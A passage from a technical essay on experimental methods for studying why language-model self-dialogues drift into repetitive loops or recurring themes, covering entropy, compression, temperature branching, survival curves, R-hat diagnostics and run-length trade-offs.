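Kong and colleagues propose a third explanation, a candidate mechanism in which the dialogue's history keeps reinforcing whatever is already common in it. Its best support is that the narrowing does not seem to require a partner. A single copy working on its own output also moved away from its starting point quickly at first and then slowed down. Mutual flattery doesn't seem necessary either. When the researchers altered Llama 3 8B's internal activity to cut its bias towards agreement by 58%, diversity did not rise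 significantly.

Feedback explains why a run stays on a subject better than it explains why separate runs arrive at the same one, since each run has its own history. A bias could lead runs to the theme, and feedback could then keep them on it, so the two explanations are compatible. Falling entropy might result from feedback rather than cause the theme.

### What each explanation predicts

The table adds the simplest possibility, that the theme is only a by-product of a loop. Most of these predictions are inferred from each account rather than stated in the sources.

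| Test | By-product of a loop | Amplified bias | Falling entropy | Feedback from history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the turns | Drops suddenly when wording starts to repeat | May stay level as the theme grows | Falls steadily, starting before the theme appears | Falls as the history builds up |
| Compression beside theme labels | Theme appears together with repetition | Theme appears before repetition or without it | Text becomes more compressible before the theme appears | Text becomes more compressible given its own history, on any theme |
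| Several temperatures | Theme disappears along with the loops | Same theme at every temperature that gives coherent text | Higher temperature delays the theme | Runs stay on a theme, but not always the same one |
| Branching midway | Theme ends soon after the loop | Theme returns even after a change of subject | Theme fades, then returns as entropy falls again | Theme lasts only while the history contains it |
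| Counting without repeats | Theme nearly vanishes | Theme remains | Theme remains up to the silent stage | Theme remains |
| Base model | Loops on assorted subjects | Lacks the chat model's theme | Moves towards similar themes | Narrows, but to its own subjects |

The first two tests need only saved data, so they come first. The others require new runs or new labels.

### Entropy from turn to turn

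For one token, entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of all possible next tokens. *ERGO* (2025) averages this quantity over each turn and tracks the change from one turn to the next. The same procedure would work for a self-dialogue.

The sampling temperature can distort the comparison. In the example with "scale", "rules" and "octopus", the entropy is 1.2 bits at T = 1 and 0.64 bits at T = 0.5, even though the model's scores are the same. Researchers should therefore compute entropy from the T = 1 probabilities, whatever temperature they use to draw tokens.

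Message length can also distort average entropy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that a model's token choices usually become more predictable as it writes a reply. A short message contains only the early, less predictable part, so its average entropy can be higher even if nothing else has changed. If messages get shorter during a dialogue, comparing the first 20 tokens of each would be fairer than comparing whole messages.

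A sudden drop in entropy at the first repeated message would point to a loop, but low entropy alone does not, because a model can be certain without repeating itself. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), groups of models worked on problems for two rounds, and in some cases their entropy fell almost to zero in the second, probably because they were confident about an answer.

The timing matters most for the LessWrong proposal, because falling entropy could not have produced the spiritual theme if entropy began to fall only after spiritual language had appeared. No published study appears to have measured this timing in a free dialogue between chat models. The test needs the model's token probabilities, so it is most practical with open models. An open model can also score a closed model's transcript, but the result then measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the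 closed model's.

### Repeated phrases and compression

Repetition is easier to measure than entropy because measuring it requires only the text. One method calculates what share of the n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, have occurred before. Another uses a compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more because it replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones. Neither method identifies themes, so the same turns also need separate theme labels.

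Kong and colleagues measured how much the earlier conversation helps to compress each block of ten rounds:

ratio = size of the block / (compressed size of history plus block − compressed size of history).

A 20-kilobyte block that adds 5 kilobytes to the compressed file has a ratio of 4, and one that adds 2 kilobytes has a ratio of 10. The ratio rose by 4.1 on average between the early and late parts of a run.

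Later text might compress better because a model's style becomes more regular. A control test for this replaced each run's history with that of another run by the same model, or with its own history shuffled or reversed. The true history improved compression more than any substitute, and its advantage grew over time, so each dialogue became more predictable from its own past. This supports the feedback explanation, but the test doesn't distinguish repeated phrases from a continuing subject that brings the same vocabulary with it.

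Kong and colleagues mainly used gzip, which only detects repetition within the previous 32 kilobytes of text. At up to 200 tokens per message, that is roughly one block of ten rounds, so the compression ratio mostly reflects recent repetition. They report results in the same direction with other compression programs and other amounts of history.

A reader of the attractor post tried something simpler and compressed each of its transcript files as a whole. The results broadly match the transcripts:

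| Transcript file | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| Trinity Large, which often looped word for word | 57 |
| Various OLMo versions | 15 to 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 and 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 |
| Pairs of different models | 3 to 4 |

But a whole file's compression ratio also depends on how long the run was and how the program saved it. Suppose that ordinary text compresses to a third of its size, and that a run has 30 messages of 2 kilobytes each. If the last 20 messages are copies of earlier ones, the 60 kilobytes contain only 20 kilobytes of new text, which compress to about 6.7, so the ratio is about 9. A run with no repetition would have the same ratio if the program had saved every message three times. If the looping run continued to 60 messages, its ratio would double to about 18, although the added messages would only be more copies.

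Duplicate storage might explain why even the most varied single-model files have ratios around 10, while the pairs have ratios of 3 or 4, close to those of ordinary English. The pairs may also be more varied, but we can't tell from the files alone. Repeated experiments also differ a lot. Three files from one OLMo checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training, have ratios of 23, 35 and 40. It would be fairer to extract each message once, cut all runs to the same length and compress each one separately.

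Both methods also miss conversations that repeat the same ideas in different words. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning models can loop in ways that checks for repeated n-grams do not catch. In the attractor post, two OLMo copies kept wishing each other safe harbours, kind tides and guiding stars, in new words each time. Low repetition is therefore good evidence against a verbatim loop, but weak evidence that a conversation is progressing.

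### Changing the temperature before or during a run

If a theme depends on a loop, raising the temperature enough to prevent the loop should remove the theme. One can test this by running the same opening prompt several times at each of several temperatures and having someone label the themes without knowing the temperature. The existing temperature sweep measured distances between texts but did not label themes, so it doesn't test this.

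Temperatures at which the text breaks down can't distinguish the explanations, since nonsense has no theme whatever the cause. A partial decline in the theme is also ambiguous, because it can happen without repetition. In the two-theme chain, the favoured theme's share fell from 96% at T = 0.5 to 64% at T = 2 without any loop of words. The result is clearest if loops disappear between two temperatures while the theme stays about as common.

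Branching makes the comparison more precise because every continuation shares the same conversation history. The experimenter saves a run once it has begun to loop, then continues it several times at the original temperature and several times at a higher one. The continuations at the original temperature are the control, because some loops would end by chance anyway.

Even a moderate increase in temperature should have a large effect on exact loops. In the earlier 12-token exchange, each token had a 95% chance of being repeated at T = 1. If a single alternative has the other 5%, the software would reproduce the whole exchange 97% of the time at T = 0.5 and 54% of the time at T = 1. The chance of ten exact repetitions in a row would drop from 72% to 0.2%. The loop could still return because the copies remain in the context, so counting repetitions over the next ten or more turns is better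 than noting only when the first change occurs.

If the loop ends but the subject stays, the theme is more than a by-product of the loop. The cause could still be amplified bias in the model or feedback from the transcript, which is so full of the theme that almost any speaker would continue it. To separate the two, the experimenter can also replace the history in some branches with a coherent conversation on another subject. If the model brings the old theme back in those branches, the history cannot be the reason.

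Two groups ran similar experiments. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a reply with random tokens and let the model continue. The range of likely next tokens widened sharply and then narrowed again in both base and chat models. Kong and colleagues introduced unrelated material into GPT-4-mini's dialogues every 30 rounds. Diversity fluctuated, but its average did not rise significantly. Both results fit a process that narrows again after a disturbance. But neither group tracked whether the same theme came back, so the results don't distinguish bias from feedback.

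### Counting themes without the repeats

Researchers can also remove the repetition from existing transcripts and count the themes again. A simple procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the first copy of each message and delete exact repetitions.
2. Delete near-copies as well, using a threshold chosen in advance, such as 90% of words in common.
3. Give the remaining messages to a labeller, in random order and without the name of the model or the temperature.
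4. Report how many runs contain the theme, as well as its share of the messages.

Suppose there are five runs of 30 messages each, and the last 24 messages of one run are the same goodbye. Farewells make up 16% of all messages, but less than 1% once the identical goodbyes are counted as one message, and they appear in only one of the five runs. GPT-5.2's procedural theme would probably remain after the same correction, since the "Growth Contract" went through several different versions.

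Counting how many runs contain a theme also prevents one extreme transcript from dominating the result, as one did for the spiral emoji in Anthropic's data. But deleting repeated messages can remove the behavior under study. If a model reliably ends in near-silence, its last 15 messages may be identical, and deleting them hides how long that state lasted. Counts with and without the repeated messages are therefore both worth reporting.

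A theme that remains after the cleaning may still not come from the model. The opening prompt could have suggested it, or the first few messages could have set a subject that the rest followed. The cleaning also doesn't remove repetition of the same idea in different words, so a high count can still come from one conversation repeating itself.

### Base models and training checkpoints

Comparing a chat model with its base version tests whether later training introduced the theme. Yang and colleagues explain why running both at a temperature of 1 doesn't make the comparison fair. They use a "branching factor", the average number of plausible next tokens, which is e raised to the average entropy (calculated with natural logarithms). A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4.

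At T = 1 and top-p = 0.9, the chat versions of Llama generally had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base versions. The gap could be as large as 12 for a base version and 1.2 for a chat version at the start of a reply. A model has a branching factor of about 1.2 if it gives one token a 95% chance and another 5%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would still leave the first token with an 88% chance. So a chat model can sound much the same at ordinary temperatures because it has few alternatives to choose from. The top-p cut probably exaggerates how few there are, because the researchers calculated the factor after the cut had removed the least likely tokens.

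The chat models were also less sensitive than base models to decoding settings on science questions. Moving from T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to T = 1 without a cutoff lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 19% in its base version but 3% in its chat version. Yang and colleagues report a loss below 10% for chat models, but an 8-billion-parameter chat model in the same table lost 20%, compared with 31% for its base version. Small chat models may therefore still respond noticeably to temperature.

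An experimenter comparing a base model with a chat model should match their entropy, as in the test suggested for Mohammadi's "hot" and "cold" models, and give both the same opening. Yang and colleagues found that a few words from a chat model greatly narrowed a base model's next-token choices. If a base model becomes spiritual only after a chat model has written the first message, that message may have introduced the theme. Even if the matched models differ, the comparison doesn't show which part of the chat model's later training was responsible.

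Intermediate checkpoints can narrow this down. The author of the attractor post ran the same five-prompt experiment on OLMo models saved at different stages of training:

| Training stage | What the dialogues looked like |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, step 1,000 | Repeated safety rules, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts |
| Imitating example answers, step 6,000 | Exact two-message loops in all five runs |
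| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Programming tutorials, a fantasy story that advanced, plans for a festival |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing and the light of the vampire squid |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Near-silent, meditative exchanges in four of five runs |

The checkpoints come from two versions of OLMo 3, so they don't form a single sequence. The middle row comes from the version trained to answer directly, and the reinforcement-learning rows come from the version trained to reason.

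Even so, these results complicate the idea that decoding causes the loops. If the sampling settings stayed constant, the change from exact loops to varied text must have come from training. Decoding can sustain a loop, but some checkpoints are much more prone to loops than others under the same settings. The theme also changed separately from the exact loops. The meditative exchanges appeared late in reinforcement learning, after a stage with little repetition, so leftover copying from early training doesn't explain them well.

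The post suggests that long dialogues may push a model so far from its usual conversations that it reverts to base-model behavior. The early loops support this, since they resemble base-model text. But GPT-5.2 was still offering to tailor its advice, as chat models do, shortly before its climbing dialogue froze.

Results from the earlier OLMo 2 are further evidence that loops and narrow token choices are different things. Yang and colleagues measured its branching factor on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter version, learning from example answers lowered the factor by 42%, and learning from pairs of answers then lowered it by another 20% or so. But the reader's compression ratios for the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 20 after the first stage to 17 after the second, when they should have risen if narrow choices alone caused loops. The two sets of measurements come from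 different model sizes and tasks, and whole-file ratios are a rough guide to repetition. Running both measurements on the same dialogues would show whether a model can have fewer choices at each token and still be less likely to loop.

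## Choosing how long and how often to run a dialogue

Runs of the same experiment can start to loop at very different turns, so a fixed stopping point cuts some off before they loop. When Maiti and colleagues stopped their 50 dialogues between two base models, 15 had not fallen into repetition. Those 15 might have looped soon after, much later or never, so recording them as runs that "did not converge" would treat an unknown outcome as a known one.

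A short run can also be misleading because a dialogue may level off only temporarily. For example, the test user who kept sending "hi" to Claude Mythos Preview would have seen only the storytelling phase if they had stopped at turn 30.

### Survival curves for the start of convergence

Medical researchers also have unfinished cases when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call these cases right-censored, which means the event had not happened by the last observation, so its time is known only to be later than that. Survival analysis counts each case for as long as it was observed.

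In a self-dialogue, the event is the start of convergence. The hazard h(t) is the chance that a run starts to converge at turn t, given that it has not done so before. The survival curve S(t) is the share of runs that have still not converged after turn t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Researchers already apply this method to other kinds of conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) tracks when a model under pressure first gives a wrong answer, over at most eight rounds. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tracks the first unsafe reply within ten turns, using the Kaplan–Meier estimator. This estimates the hazard at each turn as the number of runs in which the event happens at that turn, divided by the number still under observation in which it had not happened earlier.

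Suppose two of ten runs start to loop at turn 12, a budget limit ends four others at turn 20, and one of the remaining four starts to loop at turn 25. The estimated share without a loop after turn 25 is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4) = 60%. Counting the four stopped runs as loop-free would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 50%. The estimate assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to looping, so it fails if the experimenter stops runs because they look dull.

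The curve also depends on what counts as convergence. Maiti and colleagues read the transcripts and also tried an automatic rule that marks a run as converged when the distance between consecutive messages stays below a cutoff three times in a row. They chose the cutoffs by comparison with runs they had labelled by hand. Such a rule misses a loop that begins in the last couple of messages. It also helps to redraw the curve with several cutoffs, as *SaFeR-Steer* does with its safety threshold.

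### From 35 loops in 50 runs to a forecast

Maiti and colleagues ran each dialogue for 25 exchanges of two messages, and 35 of the 50 runs looped. If a run that hasn't yet looped had the same chance h of starting to loop at every exchange, then (1 − h)²⁵ = 0.30, so h is about 4.7%. At that rate, 95% of runs would have looped by exchange 62. The true share of runs that loop by exchange 25 could plausibly be between 56% and 81%, which would put the 95% point anywhere from exchange 45 to exchange 91.

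Leaving out the 15 unfinished runs would make the average too low. Under the same assumption of a 4.7% chance of looping per exchange, loops would start at exchange 21 on average, but the average among runs that looped within 25 exchanges would be only about 10.6. The restricted mean, which is the average number of exchanges before a run loops or reaches the limit, doesn't require predicting when unfinished runs would loop. Here it would be 14.9 out of 25.

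The risk of looping is unlikely to stay constant, however. The models usually stayed coherent for several messages first, and each repetition makes the next more likely, so the risk within a run probably starts low and then rises. Differences between runs have the opposite effect, because the most prone runs loop first and leave a lower average risk among the rest. Suppose that 65% of openings lead to a 12% risk per exchange and the other 35% to a 1% risk. About 70% of runs would loop within 25 exchanges, as in the experiment. Nearly all the high-risk runs would have looped by then, so the total would reach only 81% by exchange 62 and 95% by exchange 194.

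*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which hazards also varied over time. Eight models took a version of the marshmallow test, a classic study of children's self-control. At each of 20 steps, the model could eat one marshmallow and end the episode, or keep waiting for two. About 6% of the 84,540 episodes ended at the first step. If the hazard had stayed at that level, 72% would have ended by the last step, but the actual figure was about 17%. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini, high at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and high both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B.

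Exchange 62 is therefore a starting point for planning a longer experiment, not a prediction. If a follow-up recorded when each loop began, researchers could estimate the hazard separately for each block of five exchanges instead of assuming a constant rate.

### Four checks for long-run behaviour

Statisticians have a similar problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples from a complicated distribution by simulating a Markov chain until its starting point no longer matters. Their checks also work for dialogues, if the experimenter measures something at each turn or block of turns, such as distance from the opening or the presence of a theme:

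1. The measurement shows no trend in the late part of the run.
2. Runs from different openings give similar results.
3. Doubling the length doesn't change the answer.
4. After a disturbance, the dialogue returns to where it was.

The usual statistic for the second check is R̂ ("R-hat"), which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, write it as

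R̂ = √[(N − 1)/N + B/W].

N is the number of measurements per run, B is the variance of the runs' averages, and W is the average variance within a run. If the measurements are distributed the same way in every run, B is small compared with W and R̂ is close to 1.

Suppose four runs each have 100 late measurements with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two runs average 0.2 and two average 0.4. Then B is 0.0133, W is 0.0025 and R̂ is 2.5, even if each run looks flat on its own. If the averages were 0.295 and 0.305 instead, R̂ would be 1.00.

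In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues recommend at least four chains from varied starting points and an R̂ below 1.01. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which reveals drift that all the chains share. The older limit of 1.1 is too lenient. In an example from *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019), R̂ fell below 1.1 within 100 steps, when the standard error was still a tenth of the estimate.

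Self-dialogues rarely produce enough data for such strict limits. Margossian and Gelman repeated one analysis five times with four chains of ten draws each, and R̂ ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, even though the chains had practically settled. With 1,000 draws per chain, it was 1.00 every time. For a few runs with 20 blocks each, an R̂ of 2.5 is a clear sign that the runs disagree, but 1.05 is weak evidence for or against agreement.

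R̂ can also fail to detect a frozen run. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the others' variance, and the traditional R̂ did not detect the difference because the chains' averages matched. A dialogue stuck in a verbatim loop could go undetected for the same reason if its constant value was close to the other runs' average. Researchers can catch this by also computing R̂ on each measurement's distance from the overall median.

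### How a slow dialogue passes the first check

For example, a dialogue might always be on theme A or theme B and have a 1% chance per turn of switching. In the long run it would spend half its time on each theme, but each stay would last 100 turns on average. The table shows how 30-turn runs of this dialogue would do on the four checks.

| Check | What would happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No late trend | 75% of runs never switch, so they look flat from beginning to end. | Usually passes |
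| Different openings | At turn 30, 78% of runs that began on A are on A, compared with 22% of those that began on B. | Fails |
| Doubled length | Of the runs that had not switched by turn 30, 26% switch by turn 60. | Fails, given enough runs |
| Disturbance | A run pushed from A to B has only a 9% chance of being on A ten turns later. | Fails |

Doubling the length of a single run would miss the problem about three times in four. Doubling six runs that had not yet switched would give an 84% chance that at least one would switch in the second half.

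Geyer, in *Introduction to MCMC*, calls this pseudo-convergence, where a chain looks settled because it has not yet left the region where it started. Geyer is sceptical of the second check too, because it works only if at least one run starts in each region where a chain can get stuck. Nobody can guarantee that for a chain they know only from its output. Otherwise, agreement between runs gives false confidence. Geyer mentions samplers that seemed settled until they reached a new region after weeks of running.

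This objection applies to self-dialogues that all open with variations on "You have complete freedom". Such openings may lead the dialogues into the same region, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A better set would include openings on concrete subjects, such as climbing, and some runs that start partway through an existing conversation on another topic.

Disagreement between runs is also harder to interpret in a dialogue than in a Markov chain simulation. Models that see the full transcript may keep to their early theme indefinitely, as in the earlier example of an ideal Bayesian reader. R̂ would then stay high however long the runs were. In that case the long-run result is several end states, and the useful figure is the share of runs that settle into each.

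The fourth check needs a disturbance strong enough to move the dialogue. Kong and colleagues introduced unrelated passages every 30 rounds, but these did not redirect the dialogues for long. Away from the disturbances, the three runs stayed at an average distance of 0.203 from their opening. However, the program never saved the passages to the models' long-term memory, which still held the old conversation. A harder test would write the disturbance into the history and track the theme as well as the distance.

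### More turns or more runs

The error in any estimate of long-run behaviour has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Stopping too early biases estimates of long-run behavior, and chance differences between runs add variance. Margossian and Gelman point out that additional chains reduce only the variance. If a theme fills 40% of messages around turn 30 but 80% in the long run, a thousand 30-turn runs would measure the 40% very precisely without showing that the share later rises to 80%.

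Additional turns can reduce both parts, but only if the dialogue keeps moving between themes. In a run that stays on its first theme, turn 500 adds almost nothing to what turn 100 showed about which themes the model favours, and the whole run counts as roughly one observation. Geyer prefers one very long run to many short ones, because only a long run can reach a region that nobody thought to start in. That advice suits dialogues with truncated history better than those with full history, where a run may never change its theme.

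Researchers also disagree about discarding the early part of a run. Margossian and Gelman suggest dropping roughly the first half as a starting point, whereas Geyer thinks this is unnecessary if the chain begins somewhere typical. The opening of a self-dialogue is seldom typical of what follows, so it makes sense to leave out the early turns when estimating long-run behaviour, though any account of how the dialogue got there should include them.

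With full history, a model reads k − 1 earlier messages to write message k. A run of n messages with m tokens each therefore requires reading

m × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

If each message is 300 tokens long and the models reread the whole conversation at every turn, they read about 130,000 tokens over 30 turns and 150 million over 1,000 turns. One run of 1,000 turns therefore requires as much reading as 1,148 runs of 30 turns, but produces only 33 times as much text as one of them. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading. Some services charge less for rereading an unchanged beginning, which narrows the gap in price. With truncation, the reading grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

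The next table compares three ways to use about six million input tokens when each turn includes the full history. The margin of error is for the share of runs that end on a given theme, assuming the true share is near 50%.

| Plan | Tokens read | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 46 runs of 30 turns | 6.0 million | about 14 percentage points |
| 11 runs of 60 turns | 5.8 million | about 30 percentage points |
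| 1 run of 200 turns | 6.0 million | no estimate possible |

Kong and colleagues' check with six runs per model shows how much additional runs help. They estimated the standard error of cross-run diversity with a jackknife, which leaves out one run at a time and records how much the result changes, and repeated this for every possible subset of three, four and five runs. The averages across five models were:

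| Runs per model | Mean standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0664 |
| 4 | 0.0461 |
| 5 | 0.0379 |
| 6 | 0.0329 |

Doubling the number of runs halved the error, whereas under the usual square-root rule it would have fallen only to 0.047. One reason may be that cross-run diversity is computed from pairs of runs, and six runs form 15 pairs while three runs form only three. A jackknife on three runs is also crude, because leaving one out reduces the data to a single pair. The error fell less for Claude Sonnet 5 (from 0.036 to 0.027) than for GPT-5.6 Terra (from 0.097 to 0.042).

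Based on these figures, for an average model, two conditions with three runs each would have to differ by about 0.18 to stand out from chance. With six runs each, a difference of about 0.09 would be enough. Three runs per condition could therefore miss a shift of 0.16, the average distance between a model's clusters of meaning.

### Can a short run predict the plateau?

If the beginning of a run predicted its late behaviour, experimenters could avoid most of the cost of long runs. Kong and colleagues' forecast, which missed the late distance by 0.060 on average, came from a curve fitted to the first 50 of 1,000 rounds:

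predicted distance at round t = d × [1 − exp(−g(t − 1))].

Here d is the level at which the curve flattens and g controls how quickly it gets there. For rounds 951 to 1,000, the predicted and actual distances from the first round had a correlation of 0.69 across the 15 runs.

The correlation suggests that the early rounds contain some information about the plateau, although part of the correlation may reflect differences between the five models rather than between individual runs. The mean error was 0.034 for Phi-4 but 0.102 for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose three runs all ended further from their opening than the curve predicted after 50 rounds. Three runs are too few to make this statistically significant, but stopping a dialogue early would produce this kind of underestimate.

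An early fit can therefore help plan an experiment, for example by showing which models need longer runs. It can't replace the long runs, because an error of 0.06 is more than a third of the typical distance between clusters. It also predicts only how far a dialogue will move, not which theme it will reach.

### A small crossed design

Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. Low temperature might encourage loops only when the models see the full transcript, for instance. A crossed design tests every combination. Bogdanov and colleagues did this on a large scale with 64 combinations of conditions for each model, at a fixed temperature of 0.5. A modest version for self-dialogues could look like this:

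| | Full transcript | Last 25 messages, opening prompt pinned |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | 12 runs of 120 turns | 12 runs of 120 turns |
| T = 1 | 12 runs of 120 turns | 12 runs of 120 turns |

Each cell's 12 runs would use the same six openings, twice each with different random draws, so that no cell has easier openings than another. Both temperatures normally give coherent text, which avoids the problems of interpreting results at T = 2. The model has to accept a temperature setting and, preferably, be one that anybody can download.

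Length, the third factor, needs no separate runs. As long as the models have no information about when the dialogue will end, the first 30 turns of a 120-turn run are equivalent to a 30-turn run. The experimenter can compare the results at turns 30, 60 and 120, then extend two runs per cell to 240 turns as a further check. The experimenter should pick those runs at random before the experiment, because choosing the ones that look unsettled would bias the comparison.

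At 300 tokens per message, the 48 runs require about 71 million input tokens, and the extensions add 29 million. The total of 100 million is less than a single 1,000-turn run with full history would require.

Bogdanov and colleagues' analysis would suit this design. It models the log-odds of the hazard, with a separate baseline αₜ for every step so that the risk can rise and fall freely:

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = αₜ + β₁ × (low temperature) + β₂ × (full transcript) + β₃ × (both).

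A positive β₁ would mean that loops start sooner at the lower temperature, and a positive β₃ would mean that this effect is stronger when the models see everything. With only 48 runs, estimating one baseline for every ten turns is more realistic than estimating one for every turn.

Even so, the design can detect only large effects. If about half of all runs loop, the difference in looping rates between two temperatures, with 24 runs each, has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. A change from 30% to 70% would be clear, but detecting a change from 45% to 55% would take hundreds of runs per temperature. The interaction β₃ is even harder to estimate because it depends on differences between cells of 12 runs.

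Whatever the design, other researchers can repeat or reinterpret the experiment only if the report states:

- the exact model versions, the dates and the service that relayed the requests
- the system prompts, opening prompts, names and roles, including which copy received the opening message
- temperature, the token-cutting rules and the order in which the software applies them, penalties, and reasoning effort, with a note on any setting left at its default
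- the cap on message length and how many messages hit it
- the number of turns, and whether a turn means one message or two
- what each model saw of the past: the window size, any pinned text, the retrieval rule, or the summary prompt with the summariser's model and temperature
- whether the models could end the conversation, and the wording of any tool that let them
- the number of runs per condition, and what differed between them
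- the definition of convergence, the turn at which each run met it, and the number of runs that had not met it when they stopped
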